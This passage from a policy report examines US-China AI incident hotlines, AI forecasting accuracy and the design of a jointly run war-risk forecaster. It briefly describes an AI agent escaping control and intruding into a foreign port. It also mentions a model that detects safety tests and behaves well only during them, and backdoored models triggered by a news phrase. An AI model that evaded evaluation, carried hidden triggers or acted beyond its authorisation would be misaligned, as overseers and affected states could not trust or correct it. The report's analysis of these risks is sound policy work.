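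Six hours later, the company finds the connection in its records. Its staff know what the agent did on their machines but may not know what it did in China. They would rather hide the failure from customers and investors, and they may not want competitors to learn what the new model can do. Beijing can't check any of this because nobody has told it. The channel connects the two governments, so it works only if the company calls American officials.

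By the twelfth hour, those officials know roughly what the company has told them. They have to decide whether a stopped port is "serious". They would also rather not reveal whether the company does work for the Pentagon or which software flaw the agent used, since their own intelligence agencies might want to use that flaw. They could send a short message saying that an American agent may have caused the failure, that nobody ordered it to, and that the company has shut it down.

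Beijing can compare the times and addresses in the message with the port's records and confirm that the intrusions have stopped, but it can't confirm that nobody ordered them. A covert attack would leave the same traces, and the attacker would issue the same denial. The shutdown doesn't help much either, because it shows that somebody in the United States could control the agent.

A list of every password and entry point the agent used would be better evidence, since an attacker who handed it over would lose access to the port. Suppose, using invented numbers, Beijing thinks that an attack and an accident are equally likely, and that an innocent sender would supply the list 90% of the time and an attacker 20% of the time. Receiving the list would lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 18%. But an attacker could leave out its best entry point, and Beijing might not be able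 to tell that the list was incomplete. The more likely Beijing thinks such an omission is, the less the list should reassure it.

In the following days, Beijing would want to know whether any copies of the agent had survived. The company could search its own computers but could not prove that no copies existed elsewhere. Beijing might ask for the agent's full records, which would show whether anyone had told it to attack. The records would also show how an advanced American model works, so Washington would probably redact them or refuse to share them. Without an agreed procedure for such requests, American officials might suspect espionage, and Chinese officials might see a refusal as a sign of guilt.

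Even an imperfect message could help in this case. If it arrived while the agent was still active, other Chinese ports could block the same passwords. If the incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan, a credible American explanation might keep Beijing from retaliating, although the dispute would also give Beijing more reason to suspect an attack.

### The case for a modest channel

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line between the two countries that carries only technical information about incidents. It would cover dangers neither government wants, such as malfunctions, loss of control, model theft, and misuse by criminals. The governments would use other channels to discuss attacks attributed to a state.

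This scope makes the two governments more likely to be honest, because each wants such incidents to stop. But in the port case, Beijing could not know at first which kind of incident it was facing. If officials had to rule out an attack before using the line, they would be unable to use it in the hours when they needed it most. A better rule would let either government send a question or a technical detail without first deciding who was to blame.

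The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in California, stresses regular contact. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The frequent line tests at the US–Russian risk reduction centers support this argument. But treaties also gave those centers regular messages to send. An AI channel has no such traffic, so the two governments would have to create some, perhaps by discussing incidents that are already public.

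Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Company representatives would also take part, which makes sense because, as in the port case, a company may know about an incident hours before its government does.

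### Mistrust, competition and unanswered calls

Some skeptics of AI diplomacy accept crisis channels. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by R Street, a free-market research group in Washington, accepts them but warns that talks could drift toward enforceable limits on American companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. This objection applies more to a treaty than to a message line, and it would be much weaker if the channel stayed voluntary.

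Competition is a more serious problem for the channel. In the interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. An American official who believes this will doubt a Chinese report of an accidental intrusion, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt an American report for similar reasons. A country that reports honestly also shows its competitor what a new model can do and where its safeguards are weak.

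China's record with crisis lines is mixed at best. During border fighting in March 1969, a Chinese operator refused to connect the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to Mao Zedong. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. In 2008 the two militaries agreed to set up a direct telephone link, but China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. China had also canceled the maritime safety talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024, so the precedent Godek and Elmgren rely on survived, but with a long gap at a time of high tension.

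China has left American crisis calls unanswered partly because Beijing refuses contact as a form of protest. Some Chinese officials also think that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. And Chinese officers often can't respond until their political leaders have decided what to say. But General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

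An AI accident might be easier to discuss than a spy plane or a balloon, because Beijing would want to stop an AI agent that was disrupting its ports. Getting political approval would still take time. Short written notices like those between Washington and Moscow would suit China better than phone calls, but only if Beijing let junior staff send them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect Beijing to find that difficult.

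### Warning before anything goes wrong

Abiri objects that incident notification works only after a problem has happened, and wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The objection slightly understates what a channel could do, since an agent that has escaped in one country may not yet have caused damage in the other. But a company can find some of the most useful warning signs before any incident, while it is still testing a model.

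Suppose an American laboratory found that its new model could recognize a widely used safety test and behave well only while the test was running. Chinese laboratories using the same test might have the same problem without knowing it. A message describing the flaw could warn them before they released a model. It would also help Chinese companies build more reliable products and show them how far the American model had advanced. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is therefore closer to an early-warning system than the incident line is, but it requires each side to help its main competitor before anything has gone wrong.

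## How well can AI forecast the events that a joint center would watch?

A warning sent before anything has gone wrong is a forecast. AI systems now forecast ordinary public events, such as company results and interest-rate decisions, about as well as the best human forecasters. The events that matter most to a joint center are much rarer, and a good score in a forecasting tournament is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict them.

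### The newest tournament results

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that gives AI systems 500 questions per round. Half concern data series such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent incidents. The other half come from prediction sites, where people bet or vote on events in the news. The systems reply before anyone knows the answers, so they cannot have read them.

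ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the questions from prediction sites, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

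The superforecasters, however, answered only once, in July 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would compare on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it promised to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

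Metaculus, a forecasting site, reports that 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament answered 297 questions about events due between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The bots did relatively worse on yes-or-no questions, the kind a warning center would mostly ask, though the samples were small.

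*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed again in the summer, to 0.26 points. It had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual people still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck plays a large part, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Together, the results suggest that AI and human forecasters are roughly equal on questions that resolve within a few months.

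### How much do the systems add to the market price?

For each question drawn from a prediction site, ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, tested whether anyone improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were clearly ahead, and neither lead remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for those two, because other people had singled them out in advance.

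ForecastBench also runs some models itself, with and without the market price. Its index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% every time. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools that the leading entrants use, so the experiment understates what a good system can do without the price.

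The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions with the market's and found them no better or worse. According to Good Judgment, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, by its own explanation.

Market prices exist only for questions that many people follow. There is no market on whether a radar crew will misread a research rocket next month, so an AI forecaster at a joint center would often lack the market prices that most entrants on ForecastBench receive.

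### Why good scores reveal little about rare events

ForecastBench bases its ratings on the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster always says *q*, the expected score is

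*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of an unavoidable part that comes from chance and a penalty for being wrong about the probability. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% scores about 0.00100, and one who always says 1% scores about 0.00108. The penalty for a tenfold error is therefore 0.00008. Dominus found that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, more than 200 times as much.

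The table shows what would happen in a tournament of 99 independent questions, the same number the Metaculus professionals answered, if each event had a 0.1% chance of occurring.

| Forecaster always says | Expected score | Score if no event happens | Score if one event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00100 | 0 | 0.01010 |
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | 0.000001 | 0.01008 |
| 1% | 0.00108 | 0.0001 | 0.01000 |

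The forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right never comes first. There is a 91% chance that none of the 99 events happens, in which case the forecaster who called them all impossible wins. If one does happen, the forecaster who overstated the danger tenfold wins. A logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then occurred, but in most tournaments none of the events would occur.

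Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, also requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent events a 0.1% chance, about one should happen. If about ten happen, the stated probabilities were probably about ten times too low.

No such sample exists for nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year since 1945, the world would have had a 92% chance of avoiding one for the next 81 years. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 44%. Eight decades without a nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

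Existing tournaments contain many questions with low probabilities. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's questions from prediction sites had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But that range includes both events with a 4% chance and events with a 0.1% chance, and a good score across it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell them apart.

### Tests limited to war and conflict

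Escalation in an armed conflict is more common than nuclear war, so researchers can at least compare forecasts with what happened. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested language models on past cases from conflict zones. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, OpenAI's GPT-4o never predicted an escalation, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A second model made the opposite mistake in the least-reported conflict zones, where it predicted escalation every time.

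A simple regression flagged all five escalations using only eleven numbers from the preceding period, without the country's name. Its F1 score, which combines hits and false warnings, was 0.37, which implies about 17 false warnings. An analyst deciding which countries to study more closely could accept that ratio of false to correct warnings, but it would be far too high for a center whose purpose is to prevent false alarms.

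GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current systems are much stronger, so its failure is poor evidence of what they can do. The result is more useful as a warning against judging them by accuracy alone, since always predicting "no escalation" would have been right in 96% of those 120 cases.

A test on past events also works only if the model hasn't already learned the outcome, either in training or from a web page that its search tool returns. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes such leaks as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. Its own test avoids them by using questions about a war that began after the models' training ended.

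### Forecasting deaths from open data

Conflict researchers have worked on such forecasts the longest. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, of deaths in conflicts that involve at least one state. It applies machine learning to public data about past violence, economies, climate and political institutions.

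PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. Large wars tend to continue, which makes the deadliest countries easier to predict. VIEWS's top three for 2026 were Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and Sudan. All three were already among the six deadliest places in the year to July 2025, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025).

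VIEWS predicts continuing wars much better than new ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier competition in which even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. A model that always predicted no change in the number of deaths beat most of the entries.

Much of the success also comes from using past violence to predict future violence. A model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only the pattern of earlier conflicts and performed nearly as well as the best version of VIEWS over 36 months. In an example from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares reached that level.

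Hegre and colleagues count no deaths in 87% of their observations, each covering one country for one month. This is part of the difficulty, because zero is usually the best single guess even where the risk is rising. A forecast of ten deaths is also ambiguous. It could mean that ten people will almost certainly die or that there is a 1% chance of a thousand deaths, and only the second would justify an urgent warning.

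The newer challenge therefore asked 13 teams for a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each. The teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. The organizers compare the whole range with the deaths that Uppsala's researchers later record, so they can penalize false confidence as well as bad guesses. According to PRIO, the organizers' own simple benchmark was still ahead of every team in February 2025.

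A war between two nuclear powers would be an extreme case of fighting breaking out in a peaceful place. The United States and China have had no battle deaths between them for decades, so a model that learns mainly from recent deaths has almost no data for forecasting a war between them.

### How steady are the forecasts?

A forecaster that two rivals share should respond sensibly to new evidence. EvolveCast, a study cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, found that language models revised their forecasts inconsistently and usually by too little. This would be a serious fault in a crisis. In the earlier worked example, a single alarm should raise the estimated chance of attack from 1% to 91%, so a system that raised it only to 5% would be badly wrong.

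The models have improved at basic arithmetic with probabilities. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities must add up to 100%. A year earlier de Neufville had thought they could not compete with the best human forecasters. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes such agents.)

A harder test is to ask the same question in other words or another language and see whether the answer changes. Metaculus gives all the bots it runs itself the same English prompt, so their scores measure accuracy but not whether a forecast would stay the same if the prompt were in Chinese.

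Those bots allow a rough comparison of American and Chinese models, because they differ only in the model and its settings. In Metaculus's spring ranking of its own bots, the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.2 averaged 7.2 points, compared with 11.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 8.9 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.9 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking shows no clear national difference, and newer models have since replaced all four. A joint center would care more about questions on which the two governments disagree, such as Taiwan, where two models that are equally accurate on car deliveries can still differ widely.

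Planted information is a danger because forecasting bots read the news before they answer. The winner of the spring tournament used several search services, including one that collects news reports. Someone might be able to shift the forecast by placing false stories where those services would find them, or by buying enough bets to move the price in a small market. A state preparing an attack would have good reason to do this to make an attack look unlikely. The ForecastBench experiment with market prices used genuine prices, but it shows how strongly a model's answer can depend on a single number in its instructions.

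Averaging the forecasts of many bots does not reliably protect against errors. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, a far worse result than that of the ten best bots. If the bots all read the same false report, their average would contain the same mistake.

### Which questions have a usable track record?

AI can already help answer questions that have a deadline within a few months, a clear test for the answer and many similar past cases. A joint center would have many such questions, which could include whether North Korea will test a long-range missile before a certain date or whether deaths in an existing war will rise next month. Anyone could check these forecasts afterward, which was impossible for several of the 2009 panel's estimates about Iran. Whether the United States will attack Iran, a question from the Metaculus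 Cup, is near the limit of what AI can help forecast because it has few close precedents.

AI has a weaker record on predicting the effects of a government's actions. Officials would want to know, for example, whether raising their alert level would make an attack more or less likely. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to still placed them below top superforecasters.

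Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Governments raise their alert levels when they already fear an attack, so attacks may be more common after an alert even if alerts deter them. The institute is trying to separate causation from correlation using *Freeciv*, a strategy game. In the game, unlike in a real crisis, researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on many times.

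AI incidents are another weak area. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that this is a special problem. Alexander cites top forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Repeated underestimates are a reason to treat low estimates of AI dangers with caution, though a single forecast proves little.

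No human or AI forecaster has a track record on nuclear war, a first war between today's great powers, or a false alarm that leads to a launch. The best available approach is probably to forecast more frequent events that might come before them, such as unannounced missile tests, collisions between military aircraft and changes in alert levels. A center could score those forecasts within a year or two. To derive a probability of war from them, it would still have to estimate how often each step leads to the next, which requires conditional forecasts about events that have rarely or never happened.

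## Would a jointly run AI forecaster favor preventing catastrophe?

An AI forecaster that two rival governments run together is still hypothetical. It might calm a government that was misreading its rival's troop movements, but it might also show an attacker that nobody expected the attack. Whether it would do more good than harm depends largely on which questions it answers and whether both governments keep using it in a crisis.

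### Building protective tools first

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the general case for such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider rapid AI progress today's greatest source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. But some uses of AI reduce such risks, and people can choose to build those first. For example, a system that screens orders for dangerous viruses is much more useful if it is running before AI makes such viruses easy to design. They think a deliberate push could bring some tools forward by many months or even years, for example by collecting training data or writing tests that developers can use to measure progress.

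They include forecasting on their list partly because a trusted system with a strong record could help "align expectations between parties". They add that people can often build a helpful tool without anyone's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require agreement. A joint forecaster lacks that advantage because a rival has to take part.

Speeding up a useful application might also speed up AI as a whole. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) responds that some tools, such as automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress. A forecaster for border incidents is probably peripheral too, since it would mostly apply existing models to new questions.

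Other proposals come closer to a joint forecaster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends using AI forecasts as nonpartisan advice in geopolitical crises. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecaster that anyone could query, but warns that such tools could help bad actors at least as much as society at large. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American policy group SCSP, proposes that the US and British security communities build warning tools together. The first of its three phases would set common standards for recording geopolitical events, because SCSP expects data to be a bigger obstacle than AI research. If two close allies need to set common standards first, rivals would too, and they would also have to check each other for tampering.

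### One question from start to finish

Suppose state A announces a two-week exercise with 20,000 troops near its border with state B. Both governments want to know the chance that the exercise will lead to fighting within 30 days.

The two states first need a question with a clear answer. They might define fighting as an exchange of fire between their soldiers within 50 kilometers of the border that kills at least one soldier by the end of day 30, with a named panel to settle disputed cases. In Forethought's sketch, software turns a vague question into several precise ones, and the user can help choose among them. Here officials from both states would choose, preferably from a standing list and months before a crisis, because a government that asked for a new question during a crisis would reveal what it was worried about. Writing such questions is practical. *When AI Navigates the Fog of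 War* used 42 checkable questions tied to 11 moments in a war that was still going on.

The forecaster then looks for similar cases. If 4 of 200 comparable exercises led to fighting, it starts at 2%. It also uses the news, commercial satellite photographs and A's official notice of the exercise, all available to both governments. On day 9, photographs show field hospitals near the border. If hospitals appear in 60% of the exercises that lead to fighting and 10% of the others, the chance rises to about 11%. A then invites B's inspectors, who find that the hospitals have no blood supplies or surgeons. If an innocent state could show this 80% of the time and an attacker could fake it 20% of the time, the forecast falls back to about 3%. A real forecaster would have to estimate such figures from a few messy cases.

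The governments may also have secret information that bears on the question. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such data without either government seeing the other's. Each state would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It would then send the encrypted file to a neutral data center that both states had built and inspected. The center would check the file against the code and run the agreed computation.

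But a commitment shows only that nobody has changed the file since, not that the file was true to begin with. The forecast could also leak secrets. If it jumped just after A submitted a file, B would learn that the file contained something alarming. A would therefore submit only reassuring files, and B would come to treat a missing file as bad news. A first version would do better to use only information that both sides can read.

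That choice also makes the model easier to check, because each government could keep a full copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a data center's operator records everything needed to repeat a computation, and a second center repeats it to see whether the results match. Both governments could do this with every forecast. It would expose a secretly switched model, but not a flaw built into the agreed one. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a secret password appears in its input, and Harack and colleagues list this as a remaining problem. For a forecaster that reads the news, the password could be a phrase in a newspaper article.

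Each government would therefore want its own secret test questions, so its rival could not prepare the model for them. Two states can probably manage the testing themselves. Uppsala University (2026) found that under bilateral treaties the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, while treaties among many states often rely on an institution. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) had already proposed in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states exchange test results on AI models, much as they exchange launch notices. They argued that such tests can show what a model does while revealing less about how its developers built it.

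Both capitals would receive the forecast automatically at the same hour every day, so that neither could act on it first or hold it back. On day 30 the panel would note whether fighting had occurred, and the forecast would be added to a public record with separate scores for each kind of question. The record would be biased against warnings that help prevent fighting. If A withdrew its hospitals because of the 11% forecast and no fighting followed, the warning might have prevented it, but the forecast would score as an overestimate.

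Each government would still decide for itself what the forecast meant, as states do with data from the center in Vienna. B might have intercepted an order that was not in the forecaster's data, and B would not have to disclose it.

### Which parts exist

| Part | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Checkable questions about wars, from researchers and forecasting sites | A list that two rivals accept |
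| Open information | News, commercial satellite photographs, notices of exercises | A shared archive of everything the model read |
| Secret information | Commitments, and some chips that hide data during a computation | A data center that both rivals trust |
| Testing | Secret test questions, recorded computations that others can repeat | A reliable way to find hidden triggers |
| Release | Automatic bulletins, as in Vienna | A promise not to withhold them |
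| Record | Public scores for AI forecasters | A record on crises between the two states |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, which is roughly what a forecaster using open information would need. The trusted data center is much further off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it might need new hardware or very strict security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find an institution that all the major powers trust, and proposes using openly designed, tamper-resistant devices on AI chips instead. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* says that neither the security needed for high-stakes negotiation nor fully verifiable neutrality in an AI arbitrator is possible today.

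A forecaster that uses only open information avoids most of these problems, but it adds less to what anyone can look up. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) points out that when troops gather on a border, prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus increasingly offer odds before experts have commented. A joint forecaster could add information that the two governments supply to each other. It would not have to follow a market price that someone can move by placing bets, and each government would know that the other had seen the forecast.

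### Fewer misread events, or better timing for an attacker

State A already knows whether it intends to attack, but the forecast shows it how its exercise looks from outside. On day 9 it learns that the hospitals have raised the estimate fivefold, and if it means no harm, it can invite inspectors or move the hospitals back. NATO could have used the same kind of information about its Able Archer exercise in 1983. The forecast also lets State B compare one alarming photograph with 200 earlier exercises.

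But an attacker could use the forecast to check whether its deception was working. If the figure stayed at 3% while A prepared a real assault, A would have reason to think the deception had worked so far. If it rose to 20%, A could postpone the attack. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues more broadly that poor awareness can invite a preemptive strike, but that better understanding can "encourage adventurism" by making a government confident of victory.

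*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that an informed AI can leave a defender worse off than it would be without one. In one of the paper's games, the AI learns the defender's type and can announce it publicly. An attacker then chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack.

A simpler game with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker gains 10 by attacking a weak defender but loses 20 by attacking a strong one. An attacker who can't tell which it faces would lose 5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. Now add an AI that tries to protect the defender and can stay silent but can't lie. It announces strength whenever it finds it, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence and attacks the weak defender, which had been safe only because nobody knew it was weak.

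In the paper's examples, the harm disappears if the AI can commit beforehand to revealing nothing, because its silence then carries no information. A joint forecaster could partly do this by answering a fixed list of questions on a fixed schedule and leaving out any question about where a state's defenses are weakest. It could also publish a broad range, such as "5 to 20%", instead of an exact figure. This would make it harder for an attacker to time an attack precisely, but it would also give the defender a vaguer warning.

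The attacker's advantage is probably smaller than it first appears. A low joint forecast doesn't reveal what B's own intelligence service thinks. A rising forecast warns B at the same time as A, which might deter some attacks. Governments can already use newspapers and betting markets to judge how much of a surprise an attack would still be. In the case of a border exercise, the joint forecast could make a deliberate attack either more or less likely.

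Faked information is a more direct threat. A could plant reassuring stories or stage the inspectors' visit. If it could fake an empty hospital 60% of the time instead of 20%, the visit would lower the forecast only from 11% to about 8%. Forethought notes that current AI systems aren't able to handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and that even with a neutral AI mediator, parties will sometimes benefit from misrepresenting their positions.

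Some questions are dangerous to forecast even if nobody cheats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It argues that they probably would not do so over AI, partly because officials may not take the prospect seriously and partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but that the danger would grow if one side's leading AI systems were evidently improving at explosive speed. A joint forecast that a rival would probably gain such an advantage within a year could supply that evidence. A forecast of slow progress might reduce the danger, since, as Pruet and colleagues argue, a government that believes it has time to respond has less reason to strike early. Because nobody could know in advance what the forecast would be, this question should probably stay off the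 list.

### Could it reduce overconfidence about winning?

A joint forecast might also help two governments reach a settlement when each expects to win a war. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 60%, so their estimates add up to 30 points more than 100%. If their combined losses from war would equal 20% of the value of what they are fighting over, they cannot find a settlement that both prefer to war. Now suppose a joint forecaster gives each side a 50% chance, and each government trusts it only enough to move halfway toward that figure. The estimates become 60% and 55%, and the excess falls to 15 points. This is less than the combined losses from war, so a settlement becomes possible.

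But A may have a better model of its own. If that model gives A a 75% chance of winning and A ignores the joint forecast, while B puts its own chance at 55%, the gap is back to 30 points. A has little reason to share its model, because that could reveal how it expects to win. Forethought worries that if more computing power keeps improving forecasts, the richest actors could use their better forecasts to outmaneuver the rest. A joint forecaster that was clearly worse than the private ones might then inform only the weaker side.

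Forecasting the winner would also require honest figures on missile stocks, readiness and plans, which states have reason to distort. The forecaster could more usefully estimate the losses from a war, because records of how long comparable wars lasted and how many people they killed are public. In the example, if both governments raised their estimate of the combined losses from 20% to 35%, a settlement would be possible even though they still disagreed by 30 points about who would win.

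### A forecast that each side knows the other has seen

When B receives a forecast of 3%, it knows that A's leaders have received the same one. A then has less reason to fear that a nervous B will strike first, and B has less reason to fear that A will act on such a fear. Two private forecasters would not have this effect even if both gave 3%, because neither government would know the other's forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that forecasting systems from different organizations may well reach similar results. If so, a joint forecaster mainly adds this shared knowledge.

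A high forecast could help cause the war it predicts. If both governments received a forecast of a 40% chance of war, each would expect the other to call up troops and might call up its own first. The governments could agree in advance that their staffs would talk before either side moved forces in response to a high forecast. Nothing would enforce this agreement, but officials might still follow it when neither side wanted a war.

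### One mistake that misleads both sides

Suppose each government has its own forecasting system, and each system wrongly signals serious danger in 5% of crises, independently of the other. A single joint system does so in only 3%.

| Chance in a given crisis (illustrative) | Two separate systems | One joint system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one government gets a false warning | 9.75% | 3% |
| Both get a false warning at once | 0.25% | 3% |

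The joint system looks much safer if one frightened government is enough to start a war. But when only one side is wrong, the other may be able to correct it, as Washington could have done in September 1983. In this example, a joint system makes simultaneous errors twelve times as likely, and when both sides are wrong, neither can correct the other.

This is the best reason to keep national judgment separate, with each government using its own sensors and analysts and, if possible, a different model. The separation may weaken in practice. An officer who has watched the joint forecaster do well for five years will find it hard to contradict, and separately built models may still share errors if they were trained on the same data.

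A joint forecaster could also make both sides too calm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War by managing, sometimes only barely, a risk that was always high. They had direct channels and usually hours to decide. A model trained on those decades may predict that crises will nearly always end quietly, and leaders reassured by its low forecasts may stop taking the precautions that kept the peace. The same paper argues that AI could help crisis management as much as it erodes it, so training on the Cold War record is not necessarily a mistake. But the forecaster's operators should state that its forecasts assume leaders remain as careful as their predecessors were.

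### If one government stops using it

Governments are most likely to stop cooperating during a crisis, as Steinbruner feared would happen with the Moscow data exchange. A forecaster with a copy in each capital has some advantage over a telephone line. Neither government could switch off the other's copy, and both copies could keep running on public information if one side stopped sending notices. Separate copies would also limit the damage if one state suddenly left the agreement, since Harack and colleagues point out that it might seize any equipment on its territory.

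However, no design can ensure that a president reads the forecast. If A withdrew during its exercise, B would no longer know whether A's leaders had seen the same figure and might take the withdrawal as a sign of attack. The two governments could reduce that danger by holding regular drills in which one side goes silent on a known date, so their staffs learn what an ordinary fault looks like.

### When would the benefits outweigh the harm?

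A joint forecaster is worth having on safety grounds only if it reduces the risk of inadvertent war by more than it raises the risk of deliberate war. Let *I* be the annual risk of inadvertent war and *D* the annual risk of deliberate war. If the forecaster cuts the first by a fraction *c* and raises the second by a fraction *g*, it lowers the total when

*cI* > *gD*

A forecaster favors preventing catastrophe if it lowers the chance of disaster, whether or not it helps either government. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) separates these effects in a model of a confrontation between two parties. The parties care partly about who prevails, while outsiders can suffer from a disaster whoever prevails. A forecaster could therefore please both governments and still be bad for everyone else.

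The table applies the criterion to a few cases. All its figures are illustrative, since nobody has reliable estimates of these risks.

| Case | Inadvertent war, per year | Deliberate war, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecaster | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 20% cut in the first risk, 30% rise in the second | 0.24% | 0.13% | 0.37% |
| The same, but silent in half of all crises | 0.264% | 0.13% | 0.394% |
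| The same, but silent in every crisis | 0.288% | 0.13% | 0.418% |
| The same changes, starting from 0.10% and 0.30% | 0.08% | 0.39% | 0.47% |

In the main case, the forecaster removes 0.06 percentage points of inadvertent risk and adds 0.03 points of deliberate risk. Deliberate risk could rise by up to 60% before the net benefit disappeared. The third and fourth cases assume that 80% of the inadvertent risk arises in crises and that an attacker benefits as much as before. If the forecaster goes silent in half of those crises, almost no net benefit remains. If it goes silent in all of them, the two countries would be safer without it.

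The last row swaps the starting risks, and the same forecaster then does considerable harm. People who think most of the danger comes from accidents should therefore favor the idea more than people who think it comes from ambition. The severity of each kind of war also matters. If a deliberate war would do twice as much harm as an inadvertent one, perhaps because the attacker planned to destroy as much as possible at the start, the harm and the benefit in the main case would cancel out exactly.

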